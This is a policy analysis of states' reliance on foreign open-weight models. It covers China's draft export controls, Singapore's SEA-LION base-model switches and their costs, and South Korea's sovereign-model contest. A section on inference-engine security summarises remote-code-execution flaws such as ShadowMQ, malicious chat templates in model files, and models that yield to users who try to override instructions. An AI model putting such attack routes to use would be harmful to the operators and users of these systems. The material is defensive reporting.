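Those who expect tighter limits can point to the July talks, which covered open models, and to the legal experts' proposal to keep the most sensitive ones in China. *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape*, an August commentary from the law firm Baker McKenzie, predicted "selective openness", in which good-enough models stay open but the most advanced do not. Alibaba's November launch appears to fit that prediction, with a closed flagship and a promise of smaller open models. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026),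 in the state-run Global Times, reported that the draft was meant to prevent the outflow of core technologies.

Others think Beijing wants the power to limit exports but has no present plan to use it on open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argued that Beijing was showing it could stop exports, without actually stopping them. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will remain free to export, and it adjusted the draft after consulting companies. Open models have also served Chinese interests well by bringing their developers users and a reputation abroad. In November the People's Daily presented Kimi K3.1 Pro as a national achievement, five weeks after the government proposed restricting models of that size.

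The second view fits the evidence better so far. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot all published weights after 16 October, and Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max seems to have been its own. But a state planning three or five years ahead should worry more about China's power to restrict exports than about its present intention. The automatic licence is a concession that officials can narrow or withdraw, possibly for reasons unrelated to the state that loses its supply. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) had already advised users in July to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would be open.

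### What a government can withhold

The draft controls would increase the potential loss for a state that builds on Chinese open-weight models. Suppose, with invented figures, that over three years such a state could move to another Chinese supplier for $13 million or to an American one for $20 million, and that staying with its current model or building its own would cost more. The state would lose at most $13 million if its developer stopped publishing, but up to $20 million if Beijing stopped every Chinese developer. The $7 million difference would give Beijing leverage that no single company had.

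The American alternative might also get worse, because American developers have learned from Chinese releases and compared their own models with them when judging safety. If a halt in Chinese releases slowed Western releases or made Western developers more cautious, the cost of switching might rise from 20 to 24.

Beijing would find it as hard as Meta to keep a published model from a single country. Private deliveries are easier to restrict by country because each has a named recipient. The commerce ministry has already promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, so political alignment may affect who gets a licence.

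Hosted models allow the most precise targeting because a provider can refuse one customer and keep serving the rest. If more Chinese developers follow Alibaba and publish only their smaller models, foreign states that want the best ones will have to use them as hosted services. That shift would give China more leverage over individual states than a rule on weights would, even though the draft does not cover hosted services.

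The US government may find it hard to cut off the supply of Chinese models. American chip controls have left Chinese developers short of computing power, but the delivery company Meituan trained a trillion-weight model entirely on Chinese chips, according to the People's Daily. A state that can run its services on either American or Chinese models is therefore safer from an order by either government than a state that uses only the better of the two.

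## Singapore's move from Llama and Gemma to Qwen

Singapore already moves between American and Chinese models, and it has published enough about the work to allow a rough estimate of the resources that switching takes. Its national programme, AI Singapore, makes SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. It trained the first version from scratch and has since further trained foreign open-weight models on the region's languages. AI Singapore chose to change base models and had time to prepare, so the resources it used are probably near the low end of what a state would need if a developer refused to supply it.

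### The versions and what lies under them

| Version | Date | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | None |
| 2 | 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) |
| 3 | By April 2025 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), Gemma 2 (Google) |
| 3.5 | 2025 | Llama 3.1 |
| 4 | From August 2025 | Gemma 3, Qwen3 (Alibaba), Apertus (a Swiss public consortium) |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) |
| 5 | November 2026 | Qwen, Nemotron |

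The Qwen-based version 4 came out in October 2025, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). The entry for version 5 relies on LLM Reference's *AI Singapore*, a model catalogue.

AI Singapore added Qwen to the models it builds on, though the press treated Alibaba's announcement of the Qwen version that November as a defection. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) is typical. Llama did disappear from the new releases after version 3.5, but by then Meta had stopped publishing new Llama models. AI Singapore kept the Gemma version it had built about two months before the Qwen announcement. In early 2026 its head of partnerships, Mark Pereira, described a "multi-architectural strategy" that he meant to expand, according to Thian, in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about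 the makings of local-language AI*. By September AI Singapore had also added Nvidia's Nemotron.

### Why AI Singapore chose Qwen

AI Singapore compares models with SEA-HELM, its own set of tests in the region's languages. Llama did poorly on them well before the move. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested small models as their developers had released them. Gemma 2 averaged 55.3, Qwen2.5 44.6 and Llama 3.1 41.5. In Tamil, an official language of Singapore, Llama scored 15 on a group of language tasks and Gemma scored 52. The team picked Gemma 2 because of those results, and also used Llama to show that its method could improve a weaker base.

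AI Singapore first chose Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, for version 4 of SEA-LION. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* attributes the choice to the model's good coverage of languages, its ability to handle images, and a size that was manageable to train and run. The public reasons for Qwen are vaguer. Computer Weekly quotes Leslie Teo, who runs SEA-LION, on AI that is "open, affordable and locally relevant". Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* stressed that the model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory and ranked first on SEA-HELM among open-source models with under 200 billion weights. Google had made similar claims for the Gemma version, which also fits on such a laptop and ranked fourth of 55 models. The two rankings cover different sets of models, so they do not show which version is better.

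In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of cultural understanding, the Qwen version led the Gemma version by roughly two to four points overall, with scores between 77 and 89. AI Singapore therefore gained only modestly by adding Qwen, and would have lost little if Alibaba had turned it away.

### What AI Singapore kept

The most valuable thing AI Singapore kept was its text. It has released over a trillion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, according to its *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. Any model can be trained on this text once it is converted into that model's tokens. The same is true of SEA-Instruct, a collection of questions and answers for instruction training. AI Singapore used it for version 3 and updated it for versions 4.5 and 4.8, on models from four different suppliers. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models generated 5 million of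 the 7.3 million pairs in the version 3 collection, but neither company can withdraw those answers because they are now text files.

The tests carried over too, since SEA-HELM can score any model. Buyers can use them instead of relying on a seller's charts. Teo also thinks they give foreign developers a reason to improve their models for the region.

Singapore's digital ministry told parliament that the programme had also taught local engineers to build and adapt models and to produce datasets (MDDI (2026)). Teo goes further in a Chinese-language interview with 何, *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它*. He argues that his team built its first model from scratch and could do so again in the worst case, so it can drop a supplier that charges too much. It is unclear how good such a model would be, and the first SEA-LION was small, with 7 billion weights.

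### What it had to redo

AI Singapore starts work on each new base model by checking its tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. Gemma 3's needed no changes, but Nemotron's needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). At 50 tokens a second, a letter written in Tamil that took 1,000 tokens and 20 seconds under the old tokeniser would take 100 seconds, and five times as much of the model's working memory. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokeniser anyway, because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the model that Nvidia had already trained. It concluded that more training text could not fully make up for the defect.

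The next step is to run small trials to find the right mixture of text. For version 3, the team tried several mixtures on 10 billion tokens each and settled on 55 per cent regional languages, 25 per cent English and 20 per cent code. The best mixture depends on the base model. Gemma 3 had apparently already been trained on most of the good public text in Indonesian, so the team got better results from text that was new to it. A ministry that switches base models can keep its text archive, but may have to select different text from it.

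After that the team does the continued pretraining, the instruction training and sometimes a merge, which blends the weights of related models. The latest versions add a form of distillation in which a larger model, the teacher, gives its own prediction for each token of the new model's answers. This is easiest when the two models share a tokeniser, and AI Singapore has used a teacher from the same family as the base each time, so changing the base also meant changing the teacher. Version 4.5 on Qwen used a Qwen teacher with 397 billion weights, and version 4.8 used a Nemotron teacher with 550 billion.

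The finished model then has to be compressed for the hardware that will run it. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection has separate compressed builds for Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, some made for particular kinds of chip. Compression can damage a model, so the team ran SEA-HELM again on at least one of these builds. Dell has tested SEA-LION models on its own machines.

The adapted model needs testing even if it is not compressed, because the training can make some skills worse. The smaller version 4.8 scored lower than the Nemotron it came from on knowledge questions in Malay, Thai and Vietnamese. AI Singapore largely leaves safety work to the user. In its published description of *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, it warns that it has not aligned the model for safety or tested it against hostile prompts. A ministry would have to do both, and repeat them for the next base model. SEA-Guard, a set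 of separate safety models that AI Singapore released in February 2026, should reduce this work because it can screen text regardless of which model wrote it.

Approval is the last step and may take the longest. Lawyers have to review a new licence, because the Gemma-based version 3 came under Google's terms and version 4.5 is under the permissive MIT licence. Security staff have to clear the new model for each use. AI Singapore publishes models and leaves approval to whoever adopts them, so its record doesn't show how long approval takes. The Pentagon, which had to get replacements for Claude through its own approvals, took eight months.

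### Why an adapter cannot move to a new model

An office may also have trained an adapter on its own documents. It cannot reuse that adapter with a new model, because the adapter was trained to correct the old model's particular weights. If W is a layer's original table of weights and B and A are the adapter's two thin tables, the layer multiplies its input by W + BA instead of W.

Suppose a layer takes two numbers and outputs two, and W has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The input (1, 2) then gives the output (3, 2). If the output in the office's examples is (5, 2), an adapter can supply the missing 2. A is the row (0, 1), which selects the second input number, and B is the column (1, 0), which adds it to the first output number. The product BA has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

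Suppose a new model does exactly the same job but stores its two numbers in the opposite order. Its W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 3).

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Output without the adapter | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Output the office wants | (5, 2) | (2, 5) |
| Output with the old adapter | (5, 2) | (3, 3) |

In the new model, the old adapter picks out the wrong number and adds it in the wrong place. A correct adapter would have the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), which one could work out by hand here because the two models differ only in the order of their numbers. Real models develop different internal arrangements through different training, and no simple reordering turns one into the other. Their sizes often differ as well. If the old model uses 4,096 numbers for each token and the new one uses 5,120, A has 4,096 columns and cannot multiply the new model's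 5,120 numbers.

Some earlier training can be reused when the old and new base models are closely related. Ng and colleagues merged the older SEA-LION 2.1, built on Llama 3, into their Llama 3.1 version. This worked because the two base models share a lineage, so they could not have merged it into Gemma. Users therefore have a small extra reason to stay with one developer's model family, but they lose that reason if the family ends, as the Llama family did.

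Retraining an adapter is cheap for an office that still has its examples. One that kept only the adapter has to collect them again.

### What each adaptation cost

*OpenSeal* (2026) puts the extra training text for version 4 at about 500 billion tokens for Gemma and 100 billion for Qwen, the latter about 0.3 per cent of the 36 trillion that Alibaba had already used. AI Singapore had published no technical report on version 4 by then, so the best figures on computing come from the versions before and after it.

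| Version and base | Extra text (billion tokens) | Chip-hours | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 200 | 10,200 | 41.5 | 61.8 |
| 3, Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 200 | 16,700 | 55.3 | 69.4 |
| 4.8, Nemotron 3 (30 billion) | 150 | 4,500 | 46.9 | 51.6 |
| 4.8, Nemotron 3 (120 billion) | 33.5 | 8,700 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The chip-hours are calculated from the reported chip counts and running times. They are approximate for version 4.8, whose system changed the number of chips during the run. The scores are from SEA-HELM, which AI Singapore revised between the two versions, so the first two rows cannot be compared with the last two.

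These runs cost between $9,000 and $33,000 each, assuming $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI's final training run for gpt-oss-120b took about 240 times as many chip-hours as the larger Nemotron adaptation. All the continued pretraining for version 4.8 ran on 32 chips, taking under five days for the smaller model and eight for the larger.

The bill for chips leaves out most of the cost, including trial runs, failures, the native speakers who check the data and the engineers' salaries. Singapore's programme has a budget of S$70 million (about US$55 million), which also pays for a second family of models (Tan, 2025, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*). If SEA-LION got half of that and spread it evenly over eight versions, each cost about US$3.4 million. This is a guess, since later versions may have had other funding, and much of the spending went on data and skills that outlast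 any one version. A state starting without such data and skills would pay more for its first switch than Singapore would for its next.

These sums also exclude the organisations that build on SEA-LION, such as the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Each has to test its own software against the new model.

### A choice of foreign suppliers

Switching can also leave a state with a weaker model, but adaptation can narrow the gap. In the table, Gemma 2 led Llama 3.1 by nearly 14 points before adaptation and by 7.5 after both had gone through much the same training. A state with good data of its own can therefore recover part of what it loses when it has to settle for a second-best supplier, which lowers the first supplier's leverage.

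Nemotron did poorly in some languages, though. Adaptation raised the smaller version's Burmese score from 3.2 to only 10.6, which is still close to useless. A ministry that works in Burmese has fewer usable alternatives than one that works in Indonesian, where the same model scored 65 before any adaptation.

AI Singapore also had help that a state refused by suppliers might not get. Google Cloud provided computers and engineers for the Gemma version and made each training step nearly twice as fast. Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen version. Suppliers offer this help to win a customer they can publicize. A government under sanctions would have to download the weights and work without such help, which its staff could do, but more slowly.

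Singapore has gained variety, but nearly every base model it has used since version 1 belongs to an American or Chinese company. If Alibaba keeps its flagships closed, as it did with Qwen4-Max, AI Singapore may still get a small open Qwen to build on but no strong new one to use as a teacher. It could then keep the old teacher or put more work into Nemotron. Teo thinks sovereignty means having such choices, and that a country without them is in a very bad position. That is a sensible aim for a country of Singapore's size, though more modest than independence.

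Singapore's choice of developers is widening. The French company Mistral opened a research hub there on 20 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral expands Singapore operations with science hub*, and had already worked with a Singaporean government agency on models that reflect local law. But the day before, new American rules had taken effect requiring licences to export certain advanced AI chips to Singapore and four other countries. AI Singapore trained versions 3 and 4.8 of its model on Nvidia chips, and would have needed them whichever company's weights it had chosen. It needs only a few dozen chips to adapt a model, so a refusal to sell it more would take years to stop that work. The refusal would sooner limit how many people could use the finished model.

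## Security flaws in the software that runs open-weight models

Whichever base model AI Singapore picks, other software has to load and run the weights. Chip makers, foundations, companies and volunteers write that software, and it has security flaws like any other. In November 2025 Oligo Security, a company that sells protection for running software, published a family of flaws it called ShadowMQ, which affected software from Nvidia and Microsoft as well as independent projects. Meta fixed its own version within two weeks of hearing about it, but the maintainers of SGLang were still dealing with the same kind of flaw in the summer of 2026.

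### What a model needs around it

When an official types a question, a short piece of code called a chat template arranges it in the layout used in the model's training, with markers showing where the user's message begins and ends. The tokeniser then cuts the result into tokens, and the inference engine runs the calculation, usually for many users at once because chips process questions more efficiently in groups. The engine relies on libraries of fast arithmetic routines for the chips, and a driver connects the operating system to the hardware.

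| Part | Who writes it | Can anyone read and change the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and chip libraries | The chip maker | Mostly not, in Nvidia's case |
| PyTorch, the general toolkit under many engines | The PyTorch Foundation's contributors, including Meta, which created it | Yes |
| vLLM | Contributors to a project that the PyTorch Foundation hosts | Yes |
| SGLang | Contributors to an independent open project | Yes |
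| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Yes |
| llama.cpp | A community that grew around one programmer's project | Yes |
| Tokeniser files and chat template | The model's developer, often with corrections from outsiders | Yes |

Companies do much of the work on the open projects too. The American software company Red Hat names itself and Meta as the main commercial contributors to vLLM. Model developers also adapt the engines to run their own releases. Muse Spark Open ran on vLLM and SGLang from the day of its release, with tuning for Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

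### ShadowMQ

When a large model runs on several machines, the parts of the engine have to send one another messages. The affected engines used a Python message format that can carry instructions as well as data, and they did not check who had sent the messages. An intruder who could reach the engine over the network could therefore run code on the server, and then read prompts, copy the weights or move on to other systems.

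Oligo first found the flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models. Oligo told Meta on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a fix on 10 October, according to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how Oligo then found nearly identical code in other engines.

| Software | Maintainer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Repaired in October 2024 |
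| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Repaired in version 0.18.2, announced in April 2025 |
| vLLM | Open project | Flaw published in May 2025; old engine left unrepaired, new engine unaffected |
| Max Server | Modular, an American company | Repaired in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open project | Repairs still incomplete in November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, as a research project | No repair by November 2025 |

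Lumelsky documents copying between the engines. One SGLang file opens with a comment that its programmers had adapted it from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, traced all the related flaws to Llama Stack. Oligo did find the flaw there first, but that does not mean the others took it from there.

vLLM's maintainers did not fix the flaw in its old engine, although Lumelsky counts the software as repaired. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, states that they decided against a fix because the change would have been too invasive and a newer engine was already the default. They advised anyone still using the old engine to keep it on a secure network. They also expected few users to spread a model over several machines in the way that exposed the flaw. A state running the largest open models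 could be one of those users, since Kimi K3.1 Pro does not fit on a single server with eight H200 chips.

Nvidia announced a fix for the flaw in a *Security Bulletin* (2025) dated 29 April. The UAE Cyber Security Council relayed the announcement the next day, swapping two digits of the flaw's reference number but giving the correct version to install. A government can pass on a fix this quickly, but in this case only Nvidia had written one.

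### SGLang in 2026

On 12 March 2026 CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published two more holes in SGLang that came from the same unsafe format. By 7 April it could point users to a repaired version, 0.5.10. On 18 May it published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), when no repair existed for these flaws. The centre had contacted the maintainers on 2 April and received no reply.

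On 30 July CERT/CC published six more unfixed flaws, one of which bypassed a filter meant to make the unsafe format safe. The maintainers had started replacing the format throughout the code, but it was still the default. CERT/CC told users which setting to change in the meantime. Not every project is this slow. The vLLM maintainers fixed a serious flaw in how it handles images in version 0.14.1, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*.

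Attackers have used at least one SGLang flaw. On 8 November 2026 somebody broke into an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, and moved from there to other systems. The intruder took account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents, and could have read the requests passing through the server that day. Some of those requests came from customers using a confidential mode, which keeps data in a protected area of the hardware that the company cannot see into. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that this mode gives no protection when the flaw is in the software running inside that area. A ministry that rents such a service therefore depends on the security of the inference software as well as the hardware.

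NEAR AI patched all its servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project, so it probably wrote the patch itself. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company did not identify the flaw or the affected versions, or say whether the project had released a fix. Other SGLang users could not tell from NEAR AI's report whether they were safe.

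### Who can repair which fault

Who fixes a security flaw depends on whether it is in the engine that runs the model, in the small files that come with the weights, or in the weights themselves.

| Fault | Example | Who can repair it | Is the model's developer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the engine | ShadowMQ | The maintainers, or any good programmer with the code | No |
| Error in the files shipped with the model | The gpt-oss chat template | Anyone who knows the layout the model expects | Only to document that layout |
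| Bad behaviour learned by the weights | Giving in to users who try to override instructions | The holder, in part, by further training; the developer, by a new release | Not for a partial repair |

Bugs in inference engines are common and often hard to spot. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, and found similar patterns of bugs across them. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the study covered 929 bugs, and over 35 per cent of them caused wrong answers, hangs or other problems without crashing the program.

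Users can easily blame the model for a bug in the engine, the software that runs it. Researchers at the University of Maryland built a tool called GRIEF, which sends an engine many overlapping requests. When something looks wrong, it replays the requests under controlled conditions and compares token probabilities to check that the engine is at fault. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) reported 15 flaws in the engines vLLM and SGLang, ten of which the engines' developers confirmed. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) reported that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. Someone who received a stranger's text would probably think the model had made it up. A ministry that made this mistake might pay to retrain a model when it only needed to update the engine.

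OpenAI's gpt-oss models shipped with errors in their chat template. Most engines use this template to lay out conversations, instead of Harmony, the library OpenAI released for that purpose. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning tools, corrected several of the errors, and some of its corrections went into OpenAI's official files, according to Unsloth's *gpt-oss*. A copy of those files on another site records a one-line correction to the template on 9 August 2025, four days after the release (Gallouédec (2025), in *Update chat_template.jinja*).

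The template still lists a channel meant for using tools as available to the model, even when the model has no tools. One user claimed, in Hugging Face's *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, that this broke nearly every task without tools. That may be exaggerated, but any holder can test the proposed change in an afternoon and keep it if it helps. Another outsider's version, Hugging Face's *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, fixes several crashes and adds checks against users who try to imitate the template's own markers.

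Microsoft made the same kind of mistake with its Phi-4 model, whose tokeniser settings and template both contained errors. Willison reported in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth found the errors and published corrected files. Outsiders can fix such errors because the files are short and readable, but they need to know the correct layout. If a developer published neither a library like Harmony nor a description of the layout, outsiders would have to work it out by trial and error.

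Nobody can correct a model's learned behaviour by editing a line of code, but a holder can fine-tune the model on examples of the right behaviour or put a separate screening model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, in front of it. Developers use further training too, as Meta did before it released Muse Spark Open. PyTorch reports that the open model shares a base model with the newer, closed Muse Spark 1.3, so part of what Meta has kept back is later training on that base. A holder could in principle attempt similar training, but it would need a great deal of hardware and would not have Meta's examples.

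### Taking a repair into a closed network

An agency that runs its model on a network with no internet connection has to bring in every repair by hand. Someone with a connected computer reads the security notices and checks whether each flaw affects the agency's setup, since several of the SGLang flaws matter only if the engine is handling images. They then download the repaired version and all the software it depends on, because the offline servers cannot fetch anything that is missing.

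Ready-made bundles help with this. Nvidia's *SGLang Release 26.07* describes one that contains the engine, its full source code, PyTorch and Nvidia's chip libraries. The driver is separate and must be compatible with those libraries, so a small fix to the engine can require a driver update on every machine. The release notes list no known vulnerabilities. CERT/CC did not list the affected versions when it published its six flaws on 30 July, but by August the July notes were no longer good evidence that the bundle was secure.

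Staff also have to check that the download is genuine. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), in March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that routes requests between models, on the main public site for Python software. After those checks, staff bring the files in on a drive or through a one-way link. The agency runs its own test questions on the new engine on a spare server to see whether the answers have changed, then updates the other servers and keeps the old version as a fallback.

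If the agency reads notices once a week, moves files in every two weeks and tests for a week, a repair can take up to four weeks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies two weeks, until 22 June 2026, to fix a flaw in LiteLLM that attackers were already using.

Researchers are also giving users less time to install patches. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to wait an extra 30 days after a patch before publishing details. It is now dropping that allowance and will publish 90 days after it reports a flaw, repaired or not, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. If a maintainer releases a patch on day 85, the agency above finishes installing it by day 113. The details would have come out on day 115 under the old rule but will now come out on day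 90, so attackers could have them for 23 days before the agency finishes installing the patch.

Leaving an internet-facing server unpatched for 23 days would be very dangerous, because Project Zero now assumes that attacks can begin as soon as a patch appears. A closed network is safer because outsiders cannot connect to it, but attacks can still come from people and machines already inside, or from files that staff carry in. On 20 April 2026, CERT/CC described an SGLang flaw in which a malicious chat template, hidden in a downloaded model file, could run code on the server. An agency that downloads models uploaded by strangers could therefore bring in an attack with a new model. Because one inference server may handle questions from every department, a successful attack could expose all of them.

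Rushed patches can also cause outages. Experts and US officials blame them for a recent string of outages at airlines and banks, according to a Reuters report that Hackaday cites. For many engine flaws, a closed agency can reasonably switch off the affected feature, tighten access to the server and take time to test the patch.

### Could the maintainers refuse a state?

Maintainers cannot keep a state from downloading vLLM or SGLang. By April 2026 programmers had made more than 5,500 forks of SGLang (separate copies they can develop on their own), according to The Hacker News' *SGLang CVE-2026-5760 (CVSS 9.8) Enables RCE via Malicious GGUF Model Files*. Llama Stack has about 1,300 forks, and its licence lets anyone change and reuse the code, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Its maintainers have renamed it OGX, partly to show that it was never only for Llama, and it works with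 23 model providers. The software therefore remained available after Meta retreated from Llama.

Maintainers could still ignore a state's bug reports, reject its proposed changes or leave it out of private warnings about flaws, in which case it would learn of them only when they became public. SGLang's maintainers did not answer CERT/CC several times in 2026, but there is no sign that they meant harm. So far neglect, which affects every user alike, has been a bigger problem than refusal to help particular states.

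If the neglect became too serious, a state could maintain its own fork. In the ShadowMQ case, SGLang's programmers copied a flaw along with vLLM's code, and vLLM's later move to a safer engine did not fix the copy. A state with its own fork would therefore have to watch the original project, carry over each repair and add support for every new model it wanted to run. Five engineers at $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, though five is a guess. Open-weight models that write code well should reduce the work, but attackers can use them too. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

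Chip software is harder to replace because a state cannot maintain a fork of Nvidia's closed libraries. If Nvidia refused to supply new versions, the old ones would still work with the old chips, but newer engines would eventually require libraries the state did not have. The state would then have to repair an old engine on its own or switch to another maker's chips.

A state gains much more by copying an engine's code than by copying a model's weights. Programmers make the next version of an engine by editing the current one, so a state with the code and good engineers can continue the work after the maintainers stop. Meta could repair Llama Stack by replacing one message format with another. Nobody can find and correct the weights, among the 117 billion in gpt-oss-120b, that make the model comply when a user persists. A state that holds the weights can only train the model on new examples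 and then check what else has changed. It cannot produce the next generation of the model from the files alone.

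## South Korea's attempt to train its own models

A state that wants a new generation of model that no one can withhold must train its own. South Korea is trying to do this with public money, and its programme provides unusually detailed evidence of the cost. One small South Korean company trained a good model with about $15 million of computing. The government has since budgeted more than 200 times as much for a project to compete with the leading Chinese open models.

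### A contest with eliminations

The science ministry launched the programme in June 2025. It wanted Korean models with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). Fifteen groups applied, and in August the ministry chose the five led by the internet company Naver's cloud arm, the phone company SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage.

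The ministry announced 200 billion won (about $145 million) of support for the five consortia, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). Three teams would each get 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of its older H100s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*. Naver and SK Telecom were renting chips to the government for the programme, so they received none at first.

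*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) estimates that the government also spent about $45 million on data in the first round, mostly on books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. Renting 3,000 H100s for six months would cost about $26 million at $2 an hour, so the data probably cost more than the chips. The paper puts the total state budget at about $350 million, excluding the companies' own spending.

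The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained. Tests of the models counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user trials for 25.

| Round | Teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Five | The ministry dropped NC AI and Naver, then added the start-up Motif Technologies |
| August 2026 | Four | The ministry dropped Motif |
| Now planned for February 2027 | SK Telecom, LG, Upstage | Two finalists, with support through 2027 |

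### What counted as "from scratch"

NC AI missed the minimum test score in January. Naver's model did well, but it could handle pictures and sound only because Naver had added encoders from Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder is a separate network that turns an image or recording into numbers the language model can use. The vision encoder made up about 12 per cent of the model's weights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*.

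Under the rule that vice minister Ryu Je-myung set out in a briefing, transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a team must initialise its weights, setting them to values that carry no earlier training, and then train them itself. It may use open-source code and, according to Kan and colleagues, foreign designs. Ryu said that Naver had used the encoders' weights unchanged. DigitalToday's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reported that Naver had fine-tuned some of them, but that would also have broken the rule.

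The ministry said the rule was meant to avoid foreign licences that might change and to prevent teams from "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Cho Kyung-hyun, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision regrettable and argued that the strength of AI lies in combining parts from many sources, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*.

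The licence argument is weaker than the argument about experience, because Alibaba could not take back an encoder that Naver had already downloaded. A team that has never trained an encoder, however, may be unable to make the next one. Naver seems to have depended little on Alibaba's encoder. The company said it could replace it at any time, and in June Naver Cloud (2026) described a vision encoder of 637 million weights that it had trained from random starting values.

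In another dispute, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs a different AI start-up, claimed on 1 January that Upstage's Solar Open model was a copy of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Some of the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, were 96.8 per cent similar, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

High similarity between two models' normalisation weights is weak evidence of copying. These weights are often positive numbers of similar size, and any two lists of such numbers score high on cosine similarity, a common measure of whether two lists point in the same direction. For example, the unrelated lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) are 98 per cent similar. The dispute ended within days. According to DigitalToday, Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model, which the rule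 allowed, and it corrected the licence notice. The ministry's experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had cited their sources but passed both.

The rule is much looser about data than about weights. Motif's technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), states that about 70 per cent of the model's pretraining text came from Nvidia's open Nemotron collection. SK Telecom used Nvidia's text for much of its English material, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that "stronger open-source models" wrote some of the new training examples, much as Kimi K2.5 did for Inkling. If Nvidia stopped publishing its text, the finished models would be unaffected, but the teams would have to collect new text themselves for their next models.

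### How the models score

The four teams published new models in July. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined test, Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's Solar Open 2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 35 and LG's model scored 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Meta's Muse Spark had scored 52 on the same test in April. Kan and colleagues judged Motif 3 the best open model from outside China at the time, ahead of Inkling and Nvidia's largest Nemotron. Meta released Muse Spark Open six weeks later.

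The ministry eliminated Motif anyway. The index was worth only 25 points of the total, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index gave it only a four-point advantage in the contest. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last with both the experts and the users, and that users knew whose model they were trying, which may have favoured famous companies. Motif asked for a reassessment and the detailed scores, though it said it was not trying to rejoin the contest. The ministry replied that the contest also rewarded practical usefulness. That is a fair aim, but the three surviving models scored at least ten points below Motif's on the index.

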